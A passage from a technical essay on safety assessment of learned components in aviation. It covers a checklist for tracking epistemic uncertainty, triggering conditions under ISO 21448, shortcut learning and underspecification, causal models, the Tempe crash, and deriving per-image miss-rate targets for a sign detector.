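A prompt such as "expertise" is too vague to investigate, so the method describes each doubt at two levels, an idea borrowed from the sociologist James Coleman. The upper level is a relation between two parts of the system, and the lower level is the specific way one part could affect the other. In one of Leong's examples, the upper level is "an engineer repairs the runway", and the lower level is that the engineer's lack of expertise could lead to a bad repair. The assessors then know to find out who will do the repair and what training they have had.

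Assessors may be unsure about either the parts or the link between them. For example, they may not know how adding a new radar to a network of older systems affects the safety of the whole network. Or they may know that the radar exchanges messages with an older system, but not what the messages contain, because the manufacturer has not supplied the details.

Leong also asks where the gap in knowledge lies. A circuit diagram may omit a connection that exists. The safety analysis may omit an effect, such as an electrical overload when two systems operate together in extreme weather. Or the type of diagram may be wrong for the purpose, since a circuit diagram cannot show operator fatigue. Adding detail to the circuit diagram would help with the missing connection but not with the fatigue.

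### Setting priorities and tracking

A long checklist can produce more doubts than a team has time to investigate. In the second step, the assessors give each doubt a criticality score from 0 to 1, based on how likely the suspected cause is to do harm and how serious the harm would be. They then estimate the effort needed to resolve it, by averaging three more scores from 0 to 1:

expected effort = (complexity + novelty + shortage of resources) / 3

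Complexity reflects how many parts and interactions the team must understand, and novelty reflects how little past experience applies. The third score is high if the team lacks the people, equipment or time to find the answer. Plotting criticality against effort gives a chart with four quarters. Leong suggests starting with the most critical doubts, but leaves the order to the team. He warns against avoiding a doubt because resolving it would take a lot of work, since a critical doubt that is hard to resolve may be a reason to find more resources.

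The third step is an action plan covering what the team will monitor, who will monitor it and when, which finding will trigger a response, and who can then change the system. The owner closes the record when the doubt is resolved, or when the assessors are confident that the risk is acceptable despite it.

Tracking a suspected cause is suitable only if the risk is tolerable until the doubt is resolved. A team in early design can usually wait for a final specification, but just before a flight trial it may have to resolve the same doubt immediately or postpone the trial.

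New evidence can also raise new doubts. Suppose operators report that a weapon works safely in one environment, and the team wants to use it in another. The report is reassuring only if the two environments are alike in the ways that affect safety, so the team needs another record to track whether they are.

### Two braking examples

ARP4761, the predecessor of SAE's guide ARP4761A, includes a worked assessment of a fictitious aircraft. Leong and colleagues took the part that deals with slowing the aircraft on the ground, where the failure conditions include losing all braking and braking when nobody intended it. They applied the checklist to the aircrew, the ground crew, the aircraft's technical systems, the runway and the environment, and picked out three possible causes that were not obvious in the original example:

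- The pilot may be distracted while slowing the aircraft.
- On a wet runway the aircraft may hydroplane, meaning that its tyres ride on a film of water, and the automatic braking system may then fail to detect that it has landed.
- The ground crew may not have enough training to handle an emergency on the runway in bad weather.

The original assessment already listed wet runways as a condition to consider. The checklist added a specific way water could disable the automatic brakes.

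Leong and colleagues send distraction and hydroplaning straight back to the hazard assessment because both can affect the aircraft's design. They keep the training question open as an uncertainty record, since the designers may know nothing about the ground crews and may reasonably want to focus on the aircraft. The team can close the record if it later learns that the ground crews follow the international runway safety programme. If it learns instead that their emergency procedure differs from the pilots', the doubt becomes a potential hazard that the team must deal with.

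Sorting the causes requires judgement. Distraction is also uncertain, since nobody yet knows how often it would happen or how much it would delay braking. But the design team can start work on distraction now, whereas it has to wait for others to supply the facts about training.

Leong's thesis gives a second example, the same aircraft's wheel brakes. The fault tree in ARP4761 starts from the loss of all wheel braking without a warning to the crew and works down to a brake control unit with two channels. Each channel has a budgeted failure probability of 0.00575 over a five-hour flight. Since either channel can command the brakes, the probability of losing both in the tree is the product of the two figures, about 3 in 100,000.

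Under the heading "information", Leong found a possible cause missing from the tree, a logic error in the messages between the control unit and the rest of the braking system. The unit might send a message that meets the technical specification but makes the brakes do something unintended. If both channels used the same faulty logic, their failures would not be independent, and the figure for losing both would be far too low.

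Leong scored this doubt and another he found in the same tree, that a restricted view from the cockpit might slow the pilot's reaction.

| Doubt | Criticality | Complexity | Novelty | Shortage of resources | Expected effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error in messages | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Restricted view from the cockpit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In his action plan for the logic error, communication engineers study the documents that define the messages and report to a weekly safety meeting. If they find a faulty message, or one that affects safe braking, a management committee decides what to do. If they find no useful data within a month and the doubt may still affect safety, the project manager must choose another plan.

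The scores carry little information because they come from one person's judgement, and Leong accepts that two analysts may reach different results. The restricted view scored higher on criticality and lower on effort, which would normally put it first, but Leong developed a plan for the logic error because it needed more work, which made a structured plan more necessary. A later engineer would probably learn more from the written reasons for a score than from the difference between 0.7 and 0.8.

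### What seven practitioners said

Leong interviewed seven safety specialists in Singapore, three from the air force and four from the defence agency that supports it. All had at least five years' experience in safety, and two had more than 15. He showed them the method applied to a fatal collision between two trains near Wenzhou, China, in 2011, and asked them to rate a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

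On average, participants disagreed that safety assessments currently manage epistemic uncertainty well (2.4) and agreed that this uncertainty affects their trust in the results (3.7). Most participants strongly agreed that the checklist could help them identify uncertainties they might otherwise overlook. They were divided on whether the effort of using it was practical (3.0), and the more experienced participants tended to be more pessimistic. The factors for setting priorities scored 4.1 for both usefulness and practicality. Most participants strongly agreed that the questions for drawing up an action plan were useful and feasible.

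Their main worry was that nobody would have time to go through more than 300 causes in every assessment. They also said that, even with the checklist, experts must still decide which suspicions are credible. Some doubted whether anyone could sensibly score the probability and severity of something not yet understood. They expected the method to suit open-ended studies better than failure modes and effects analyses, in which the list of parts already limits the search. But when Leong tried the method on such an analysis of the wheel brakes, it added two possible causes, a sticking valve joint and an overloaded pilot who brakes by mistake.

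Some participants questioned the need for priorities, because in a strict safety culture engineers must eliminate or reduce every concern they identify. Leong replies that this rule may lead people to drop a suspicion they cannot yet substantiate, since raising it would commit the project to fixing it. A record lets them report the suspicion without first proving that it is a hazard. That could have helped the junior engineer in the imagined safety meeting who kept quiet about the pilot's workload.

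Seven interviews cannot show how other industries would respond, and none of the participants worked in a process plant. Leong came from the Singapore air force, and he acknowledges that participants may give answers to please the interviewer. The interviews collected opinions about the method but did not measure its results.

Leong did not compare teams that used the checklist with teams that did not. He or his colleagues chose the case and the causes in every worked example. For the train collision, he tried to set aside what investigators had learned, and reported that one of his four uncertainties could plausibly have led to the signalling error behind the accident, but hindsight may still have played a part. A fairer test would be to give the checklist to one of two similar teams and compare their hazard logs, much as Caseley and colleagues did with the two defence contractors.

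It is also unclear whether the method can cope with a large system, where the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of parts. The air force and the defence agency had begun to adapt the method when Leong finished his thesis. For one engineering test, they cut the checklist to 17 items, only one of them under "technology". The shorter list is quick enough to use but will prompt fewer unexpected ideas. They planned to review it after three months, and the thesis gives no results.

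### Three records for the sign detector

The No Entry sign detector can be used to compare doubts about a learned component with doubts about the people who use it. The following records are invented examples and do not describe known faults in the system Pai assessed.

| Field | Worn signs | Few airports in the training images | Crews relying on the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist heading | Environment, technology | Information | Human |
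| Link in the system | Sign to detector | Training images to detector | Alert to crew |
| Suspected cause | The network misses signs with faded paint | The network misses signs in unfamiliar surroundings | Pilots look out less for signs because they expect an alert |
| Owner | Engineer in charge of testing the detector | Engineer in charge of the training data | Airline's head of flight training |
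| Evidence that would settle it | Tests with worn signs from the airports where the aircraft will operate | Tests at airports that supplied no training images | Observation of pilots with and without the alert, over several months |
| Trigger for a response | An airport reports faded signs | An airline adds a destination | A crew passes a sign unnoticed after the detector misses it |
| What the assessor cannot fill in | How much fading matters, and why | Which features of the surroundings matter | The size of the effect, until observations are available |

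The assessor can fill in most of the fields as they would for a valve or a pump, by naming the link, choosing an owner, requesting evidence and setting a trigger.

The record for crews would be the same if a radio beacon produced the alert. The checklist already includes "complacency" and "reliance on default", and psychologists and airlines can observe where pilots look. This record could also have the largest consequences of the three. The alert is graded minor on the assumption that pilots look out for the signs themselves. If they stopped doing so and the assessors raised the grade to major, the safety objective would become 100 times stricter. If the objective were still divided among the parts in the same way, the network could miss a sign in no more than 2 out of a million taxi operations, instead of 2 out of 10,000.

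Leong's scoring could easily rank this record last. An assessor who takes the severity from the existing assessment will enter "minor" and give the doubt a low criticality, even though the doubt is about whether "minor" is right. The 737 MAX assessment was circular in the same way, because the grade for an unwanted MCAS activation depended on the pilot response that the test result called into question. When a doubt concerns the reason for a grade, the assessor should score the doubt using the grade that would apply if the reason were wrong.

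The other two records have gaps at the lower level of the causal model. For a valve, an engineer can describe how corrosion roughens a surface, how the roughness increases friction, and how much friction will stop the valve from closing, which gives inspectors a limit to check for. For the network, the assessor can record "faded paint" as the cause and "missed sign" as the effect, but cannot give a comparable account of what happens in between, because no engineer wrote the rule that connects them.

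Without that account, it is harder to say what evidence would be enough. Suppose the network recognises every evenly faded sign in a test. If the paint on another sign has peeled in patches, the assessor knows of no mechanism that would justify expecting the network to recognise that sign too. The assessor can record "test worn signs", but cannot specify how worn they must be or which kinds of wear to include.

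The record about airports has the same difficulty. It resembles Leong's example of a weapon used in two environments, but engineers can compare those environments by temperature, humidity and vibration because they know that these affect the weapon. The difference that matters to the network might be the colour of the buildings behind the sign, the height of its post or the angle of the winter sun. Good results at one new airport reduce doubt about that airport, but how far they apply to the next one depends on similarities that the assessor cannot yet define.

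The effort scores are still usable, since a team can estimate how much work it would take to photograph signs at 20 more airports. The criticality score for these two records is mostly guesswork, because the assessor knows the severity but has little basis for estimating the probability before the tests. Practitioners raised this objection for conventional systems too, but failure records or physical reasoning can often provide a rough estimate of the probability for those systems.

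## Hazard causes in a learned component

Faded paint and unfamiliar surroundings, the suspected causes in two of the sign detector's uncertainty records, are circumstances in which the detector operates rather than faults in it. A hazard arises only when such a circumstance occurs and the network handles it poorly. If a network handles faded paint poorly, for example, that weakness does no harm at an airport where all the paint is fresh. The hazard can arise even when every part of the system works as built.

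ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard published in 2022, covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in a system's specification or performance. Engineers using it also look for triggering conditions, the operating circumstances in which such a shortcoming leads to hazardous behaviour. Its companion, ISO 26262, covers hardware faults and software errors. ISO 21448 was originally developed for driver assistance, but *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes it as well suited to learned components, whose hazardous behaviour usually comes from inaccuracies in the trained model rather than from a fault while the model is running.

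### One missed sign, four explanations

Suppose an aircraft taxis past a No Entry sign and the crew gets no alert. Assume the detector should confirm a sign when 8 of 12 images of it are positive. The following explanations are invented.

| Explanation | What happened | What an investigator would find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | Moisture in a connector blanked the camera's picture | A corroded connector | Replace the connector |
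| Coding error | The counting code skipped every second image, so it could never reach eight | A line of code that contradicts the specification | Correct the line |
| Wrong requirement | The specification asked for 11 positives, and the network gave ten | Code that matches the specification, and a specification that does not match the safety analysis | Change the requirement |
| Insufficient performance | The sun was low behind the sign, and the network recognised it in only three images | No broken part, faulty line or wrong requirement | Train on more such images, change the camera, or rule out use in low sun |

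ISO 21448 classes the last two causes as functional insufficiencies, one of specification and one of performance. The last is easy to reproduce, because a frozen network will miss the sign again whenever the investigator replays the same images, but it is much harder to explain. The investigator can see that the sun was low, but the trigger might have been a shadow across the sign or glare from a wet taxiway, and only further tests can show which.

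Conventional equipment can also perform badly when nothing is broken. In an example from Leong and colleagues, water on the runway keeps an automatic braking system from detecting a landing. The water is a triggering condition in the ISO sense. But the rule for detecting a landing is in the system's specification, so an engineer who considers water on the runway can work out what the system will do.

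The aim under ISO 21448 is to identify unknown triggering conditions and then make the known ones safe. For a learned component, the known conditions are inputs that have already revealed an error. The unknown ones include inputs that the developers left out of training and testing because they thought some feature of the scene was irrelevant. Four obstacles make unknown conditions hard to identify.

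### The gap between intention and specification

Engineers must define correct behaviour before they can identify a shortcoming. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* treats the requirement on a model as a contract under which the output must satisfy certain guarantees for every input that satisfies certain assumptions. For the detector, the assumptions might be daylight and a clean lens, and the guarantee might be that it reports every No Entry sign in the picture.

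Both halves are hard to complete. A sign may be partly hidden by a parked vehicle, reflected in a terminal window, or turned towards a different taxiway. The engineers presumably want an alert only for the partly hidden sign, but may never have written that down. Similarly, "daylight" does not specify the sun's position. A pilot fills in such details from experience, but when a machine does the task, somebody has to supply them.

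The semantic gap is the difference between the function people intend and the one they specify. It also arises when engineers translate a goal for the whole system into something they can measure. For example, they want crews not to turn onto closed taxiways, but they measure the share of signs the network finds. A network could find a high share of signs overall and still miss nearly every sign at one airport.

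Conventional software has the same problem if it does the same job. Programmers writing a sign detector by hand, with rules for red discs and white bars, would also have to decide how to handle hidden and reflected signs. The gap comes mainly from having to interpret a picture. A radio beacon at each closed taxiway would close most of it by removing that task. Learning changes how the details missing from the specification get filled in, because a programmer makes a choice that others can read in the code, whereas a network fills them in from its training images.

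### Dependence on training data

The images and labels thus act as an implicit specification, whether or not anybody has reviewed them as one. If the labellers marked half-hidden signs as "no sign", the network will tend to do the same. If a program shrank every image before training, distant signs may have become a few red dots that no network could learn from.

The choice of training data can also weaken a detector in ways that cannot be seen in its test scores. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied detectors trained first on a broad collection of everyday images and then on a small, specialised one. A typical specialised set has 247 labelled images and 22 classes of object. They counted how many of 21,861 objects outside the specialised classes each detector put a box around, before and after the second stage of training. A box counted if the area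 it shared with the object's true outline was at least half the total area the two covered.

For one detector, OWLv2, the share fell from 98% to 78%, and from 90% to 38% under a stricter overlap of 70%. Accuracy on the specialised task rose at the same time. The test images for that task contained none of the other objects, so no score computed from them could have revealed the loss. Whether such a loss is a hazard cause depends on the component's function. It would hardly matter if the component only looks for No Entry signs, but it could be serious if the component has to stop an aircraft from hitting any object on the taxiway.

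Conventional software also depends on data. A navigation computer with a wrong runway position in its database will give wrong guidance even if its code is correct, but an engineer can look up the entry, correct it and know which flights it affected. The effect of a wrong label isn't stored in one place in a trained network, because training blends it with the effects of thousands of other labels across many parameters. Removing that effect means correcting the label and retraining the network, which can change answers that were right before.

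### Reliance on incidental features

Training adjusts the network towards any feature that separates the labelled classes, including features that only happen to accompany the right answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin lesion classifier that relied strongly on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so the marks were a good guide in the training images. They would be missing in use, because the classifier is meant to help the doctor make that judgement.

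Such reliance is called shortcut learning. If most of the No Entry signs in an airport's training images stood next to a service road, the network might respond partly to the road's painted edge. The network would pass its tests and then miss a sign where the edge had worn away, and investigators would find nothing wrong with the sign.

Developers can check for a suspected shortcut by altering only that feature of an image. If digitally removing the painted edge changes the model's answer from "sign" to "no sign", they have found a hazard cause. The test takes little effort and is fairly convincing, but somebody must first suspect the painted edge, and an image has many features that could be shortcuts.

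Programmers use incidental features too. For instance, software can use wheel speed to infer that an aircraft has landed, but this inference fails on a wet runway. However, the programmer chose that substitute and the specification records it, so a reviewer can ask when it would mislead. Nobody chose the network's substitutes or listed them in a document, so a reviewer is much less likely to find the same kind of mistake by reading the documentation.

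### Underspecification

Networks trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts, so what engineers learn from studying one network may not apply to the next. D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that the same training procedure can often produce many models that score equally well on test data similar to the training data but have learned different rules. They call such a procedure underspecified. Which model it produces may depend only on the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the network's starting values.

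They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same data and procedure but a different random seed each time. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on about 300 million images, varying only the random choices in its final stage of training. They tested all the copies on deliberately degraded pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

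| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures. A copy's ordinary score did little to predict its score on those pictures. The copies also made different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about 25% of ordinary pictures of the objects that ObjectNet covers, and on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet.

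Medical classifiers gave weaker evidence of the same kind. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin classifier differed in how well they performed on different skin types, but small samples could explain most of that variation, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

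The table also supports a more hopeful reading, because testing one copy would have shown a team that all of them were bad at pixelated pictures. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, far more than the differences between copies. The team still could not have known which pictures another copy would get wrong.

These models are old, but the effect persists in recent detectors. Bui and colleagues trained five copies of one detector by the same recipe. The share of unfamiliar objects that the copies located varied by 2.25 percentage points, and the copy that was most accurate on the specialised test located the fewest. They also trained two detectors by different recipes to exactly the same accuracy, and these differed by 11.37 points on the same measure. Part of the weakness was again shared, since three detector designs with no training in common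 missed mostly the same kinds of object.

Repeating training a few times may not be enough to measure how much results vary with the random seed. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), one score for a crop disease detector had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three seeds, but 2.5 points after two more seeds were added. The differences between five versions of the detector, one of them 12 times the size of another, were no larger than a change of seed would explain. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes from simulations that developers in medical imaging need stronger evidence to claim that one model is better than another once they allow for the effect of the seed.

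An aircraft ultimately uses only one frozen version of a network, and the makers can test that version in any conditions they think of. Underspecification therefore mainly reduces the value of experience with other versions. Service records from one pump are good evidence about the next pump of the same type. Test results from a prototype network are good evidence about its broad weaknesses, but poor evidence about which scenes its successor will miss.

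Ordinary software has a mild version of this problem. Two programmers working from a vague specification can write programs that pass the same tests but behave differently on untested inputs. However, a reviewer can compare the two programs and find the difference, and recompiling either one does not change the rules it follows.

### Conventional analyses applied to learned components

These obstacles affect each of the usual methods at a different point. A failure modes and effects analysis cannot usefully start from a network's smallest parts, because nobody can trace a missed sign to one adjustable number being slightly too high. Analysts can instead treat the network as a single part and list its wrong outputs: it misses a sign, reports one that is not there, or recognises one in too few images. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* mentions a version of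 the method for classifiers that Salay and colleagues published in 2019. Listing wrong outputs helps engineers trace effects upwards to the crew alert, but it helps little with causes, because the missed sign is what the assessor wants to explain.

The guide words of a hazard and operability study are more productive if a team applies them to the scene in front of the camera. "Less light" suggests dusk, "part of" suggests a sign half hidden by a vehicle, and "other than" suggests a round red advertisement. Each of these is a possible triggering condition that the team can test. A few quantities, such as flow and pressure, describe most of what matters in a pipe, but no such short list describes an image. The team has to choose its own quantities and may leave out one that the network depends on, such as the texture of a wall behind the sign.

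Analysts can extend a fault tree below Pai's basic event, "insufficient performance", by adding triggering conditions underneath it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car that uses a learned detector to avoid pedestrians. They first diagram the abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions each ability depends on. They then trace the events that lead to a hazard, arrange them in a fault tree and attach measurable conditions to the lowest events. For a failure to detect an object, these conditions include rain, fog, snow, lighting, sun angle, the car's speed and road curvature.

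The procedure for building the tree takes the relation between causes and effects as an input, so it organizes causes that analysts already know. It would not reveal, for example, that the detector misses people carrying umbrellas.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use a program that learns from simulated drives to refine the limits within which the car may operate. If the fog figure in the learned rules is visibility in metres, as in their list of conditions, one pair of rules allows fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and forbids it when visibility is better. This looks strange, because clearer air should not make pedestrians harder to detect. The rules may reflect which combinations of conditions happened to occur in the simulation, and an engineer who treated them as causal would restrict the wrong thing.

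STPA models a system as control loops. It can identify causes outside the network because analysts can treat training and deployment as processes that people control. *UniSTPA* (2025) applies STPA to a learned motorway driving system. The unsafe actions it identifies include optimising the model for fast cruising at the expense of safe merging, and setting safety thresholds so leniently that the system operates in unsuitable conditions. The suggested causes include overlooking regional differences in ramp design, which a manager can address. Another suggested cause is a model too simple to detect early signs that a driver is about to change lanes, but this is a guess about the inside of the network that STPA cannot check.

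The number of hazard causes these methods find does not, on its own, show how many they miss. *AV-SLAF*, which combines STPA with cause trees, yielded 84 pairs of performance limitation and triggering condition for driverless vehicles in a port, along with a partial cause tree for the module that plans and controls their movements. These pairs are a useful start for a test programme. Comparing the lists of two separate teams, as Caseley and colleagues did, would give a rough estimate of how many pairs are missing, but the estimate would probably be too low because a learned component may have many triggering conditions that neither team could easily imagine.

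### Causal models of the environment

Fault trees have another weakness when they include triggering conditions. The usual calculation assumes that basic events are independent, but rain, darkness and traffic are not. A Bayesian network relaxes this assumption. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. If every arrow runs from a cause to its effect, engineers can also use the network to calculate the effect of changing a variable.

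Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, show why the direction matters, using invented numbers for a camera that detects objects on the road. The weather affects both image brightness and the chance that the detector misses an object. Brightness also has its own effect on that chance. Their probabilities give the following rates of missed objects.

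| Brightness | Misses among pictures that happen to have this brightness | Misses if every picture had this brightness and the weather stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Bright pictures have the fewest misses only because most of them show sunny scenes, which are easier. Making every picture bright would not change the weather, which would still be sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%. At high brightness, the detector misses 4%, 8% and 10.5% of objects in these conditions, respectively. The weighted average miss rate is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 5.85%, the worst of the three brightness levels.

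An engineer who trusted the first column might add software that brightens the pictures, expecting fewer misses. In the example, this slightly raises the overall miss rate, from 5.5% to 5.66%, while moving pictures towards medium brightness slightly lowers it, to 5.39%.

The same reasoning applies to uncertainty records. Suppose the sign detector misses more signs at dusk. If dusk is also when service vehicles crowd the taxiways and hide the signs, a better camera will not help much. As Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but assessors need to know how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse.

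Gansch and colleagues also compare a fault tree with a causal network for a car with two different sensors. Removing dense traffic from the car's surroundings eliminates every miss in the fault tree, but only cuts misses by a factor of 3.6 in the causal network. The network includes the effect of dense traffic hiding objects from the other sensor, but Gansch and colleagues also gave it slightly imperfect "and" and "or" gates, which account for part of the difference. The network can also be used to find dangerous combinations, such as dense traffic with heavy occlusion, which makes a miss about 32 times as likely as light traffic with a clear view.

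Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues (2026) propose a broader model of the same type in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*. A structural causal model describes how each variable depends on its direct causes. Theirs covers the environment, the context and the state of the system, and adds fixed constraints and probabilities. They intend it to help engineers trace a hazard to its conditions and derive safety requirements from them, which would narrow the semantic gap. They illustrate the method with automated driving. An illustration can show that engineers are able to use such a model, but a comparison with teams working without it would be needed to show that it helps them find more causes.

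The main objection to all these models is that they leave out whatever the people who draw them don't know. Gansch and colleagues favour having experts draw the arrows and using data to fill in the probabilities. If the experts in the brightness example had forgotten the weather, their diagram would have contained a single arrow from brightness to misses. The calculation for setting the brightness high would then have returned the misleading 4.76% and led to the wrong design. The method improves on plain statistics only if the diagram includes the shared causes that matter. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) accepts a similar limit for models of driving scenarios, since the real world is too complex for designers to capture every relevant scenario in advance.

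A diagram can still be easier to criticise than an unstated assumption. A reviewer may notice that it leaves out weather. Data may also contradict it, for example if pictures of equal brightness produce more misses in snow than in sunshine. That check only works if somebody recorded the weather when collecting the pictures.

### The crash in Tempe

Even a complete list of a network's weaknesses would cover only some of the causes of an accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from earlier disasters to AI, repeats a point from systems safety: accidents can happen when every component meets its functional specification. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The crash had causes in perception, in design and in the organisation. The US National Transportation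 Safety Board published the findings of its investigation in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object, but never as a pedestrian. In ISO 21448 terms, this misclassification was a performance insufficiency, and a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road was a triggering condition. The Board's findings do not explain why the classification kept changing.

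The wrong labels need not have led to a collision, because the system was still tracking an object in the road. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The designers had not planned for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also added a one-second delay before the system responded to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while their own system was driving. An engineer could have found all of these problems by reading the design, without knowing how the classifier worked. The sign detector tolerates a momentary miss better, because it counts positive images in any order and keeps the earlier ones.

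Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and relied on that operator to watch the road and take over. She was looking at her phone. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed them to the company's safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The organisational causes would have been just as dangerous with conventional software, and a checklist like Leong's has headings for them. Retraining the classifier on pictures of people pushing bicycles would have dealt with one triggering condition, but the braking delay and the lone operator would still have been hazards under other triggering conditions.

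## Failure probabilities for learned components

A list of triggering conditions explains why the sign detector might miss a sign, but not how often it will. Engineers need that frequency for Pai's fault tree, but conventional avionics practice does not assign failure probabilities to software. Pai, like several groups working on automated driving, sets a numerical target for the learned component.

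### Why deterministic software can fail at random

A learned component can have a failure probability even though software does not wear out and a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image. The component's inputs vary at random, so its errors appear at random times. Butler and Finelli make this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, while accepting that a program is either correct or incorrect and that to this extent its reliability is meaningless.

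Pai makes the same argument for a trained model and turns it into a definition:

Pr(failure) = Σ 1(*x*) · Pr(*x*)

The sum runs over every possible input *x*. Pr(*x*) is the probability of meeting that input in service, and 1(*x*) equals 1 if the model gets the input wrong and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong.

A network's failure probability depends on how often it receives the inputs it fails on. At a hypothetical airport, the camera can deliver only three images of a sign: one in clear daylight 90% of the time, one at dusk 8% of the time, and one against a low sun 2% of the time. A network that fails only on the low-sun image has a failure probability of 2% there. At another airport, where that image turns up 10% of the time, the same network has a failure probability of 10%. The failure probability of an ordinary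 program also depends on its inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability can differ greatly between users, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another.

The dispute is therefore more about whether anyone can estimate software's failure probability well enough than about whether it has one. Aviation's software guidelines omit the number because of that doubt. Littlewood and Strigini see the same difficulty as a reason to demand evidence. They consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when assessors quantify every other risk.

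Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a position between the two. He writes from a British defence laboratory, where engineers must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He argues that they can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. Developers who only follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, already goes some way towards quantifying software reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at safety integrity level 4, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

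The case for assigning failure probabilities is stronger for learned components than for conventional software. When a test exposes an error in a conventional program, the developers normally correct it, so any failure probability they quote concerns errors that nobody has found. The developers of an image classifier expect some errors to remain, and they can count them. If a network misclassifies 10% of its test images, somebody has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and a development assurance level does not settle the question.

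### From the safety objective to a miss rate per image

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how a learned component's usual test scores relate to safety requirements. Pai works out the relation for the sign detector, starting from its target of fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000.

The software examines 12 images and confirms a sign if at least six are positive. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses at least seven. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

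Pr(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. With a miss rate of 0.1, there are 792 ways to miss exactly seven images, each with a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵. Together they contribute 4.7 missed signs in 100,000. Eight or more misses add another 0.3, for a total of about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the target rate. By this calculation, a network that misses one image in ten meets the target for signs, even though its miss rate per image is 500 times higher than the target rate.

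The number of positive images required makes a large difference to how good the network must be:

| Positive images required, out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image that meets the target |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 7 | 8% |

Developers could help a weak network pass by requiring fewer positives, but a round red advertisement would then trigger a false alert more easily. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and concedes that omitting them makes his requirements too optimistic. The earlier case study from which he took the system required five positives and allowed the network a miss rate of 19%, based on a Poisson approximation. Under the binomial formula, the system would then miss 4 signs in 10,000, twice Pai's target.

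Developers never know the true miss rate, only the rate they measure in a test. To decide how large the test should be, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a set of independent samples is likely to stray from the true value:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *n* is the number of samples, *ε* is the largest gap between the measured and true rates that the developers will tolerate, and *δ* is the highest acceptable probability of a larger gap. With six positives required, the true miss rate can be as high as 12.4%, and Pai requires a measured rate of at most 10%. He takes half the difference, 1.2 percentage points, as *ε*, and sets *δ* to 1 in 1,000. This gives a minimum of 26,393 independent samples.

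Halving the tolerance would quadruple that number. The inequality holds for any distribution, so it gives a pessimistic figure. Pai mentions the normal approximation as a possible alternative, which would require only about 6,800 samples for the same *ε* and *δ*. Both methods need independent samples that represent the conditions of use, so 12 images from one approach to a sign do not count as 12 samples.

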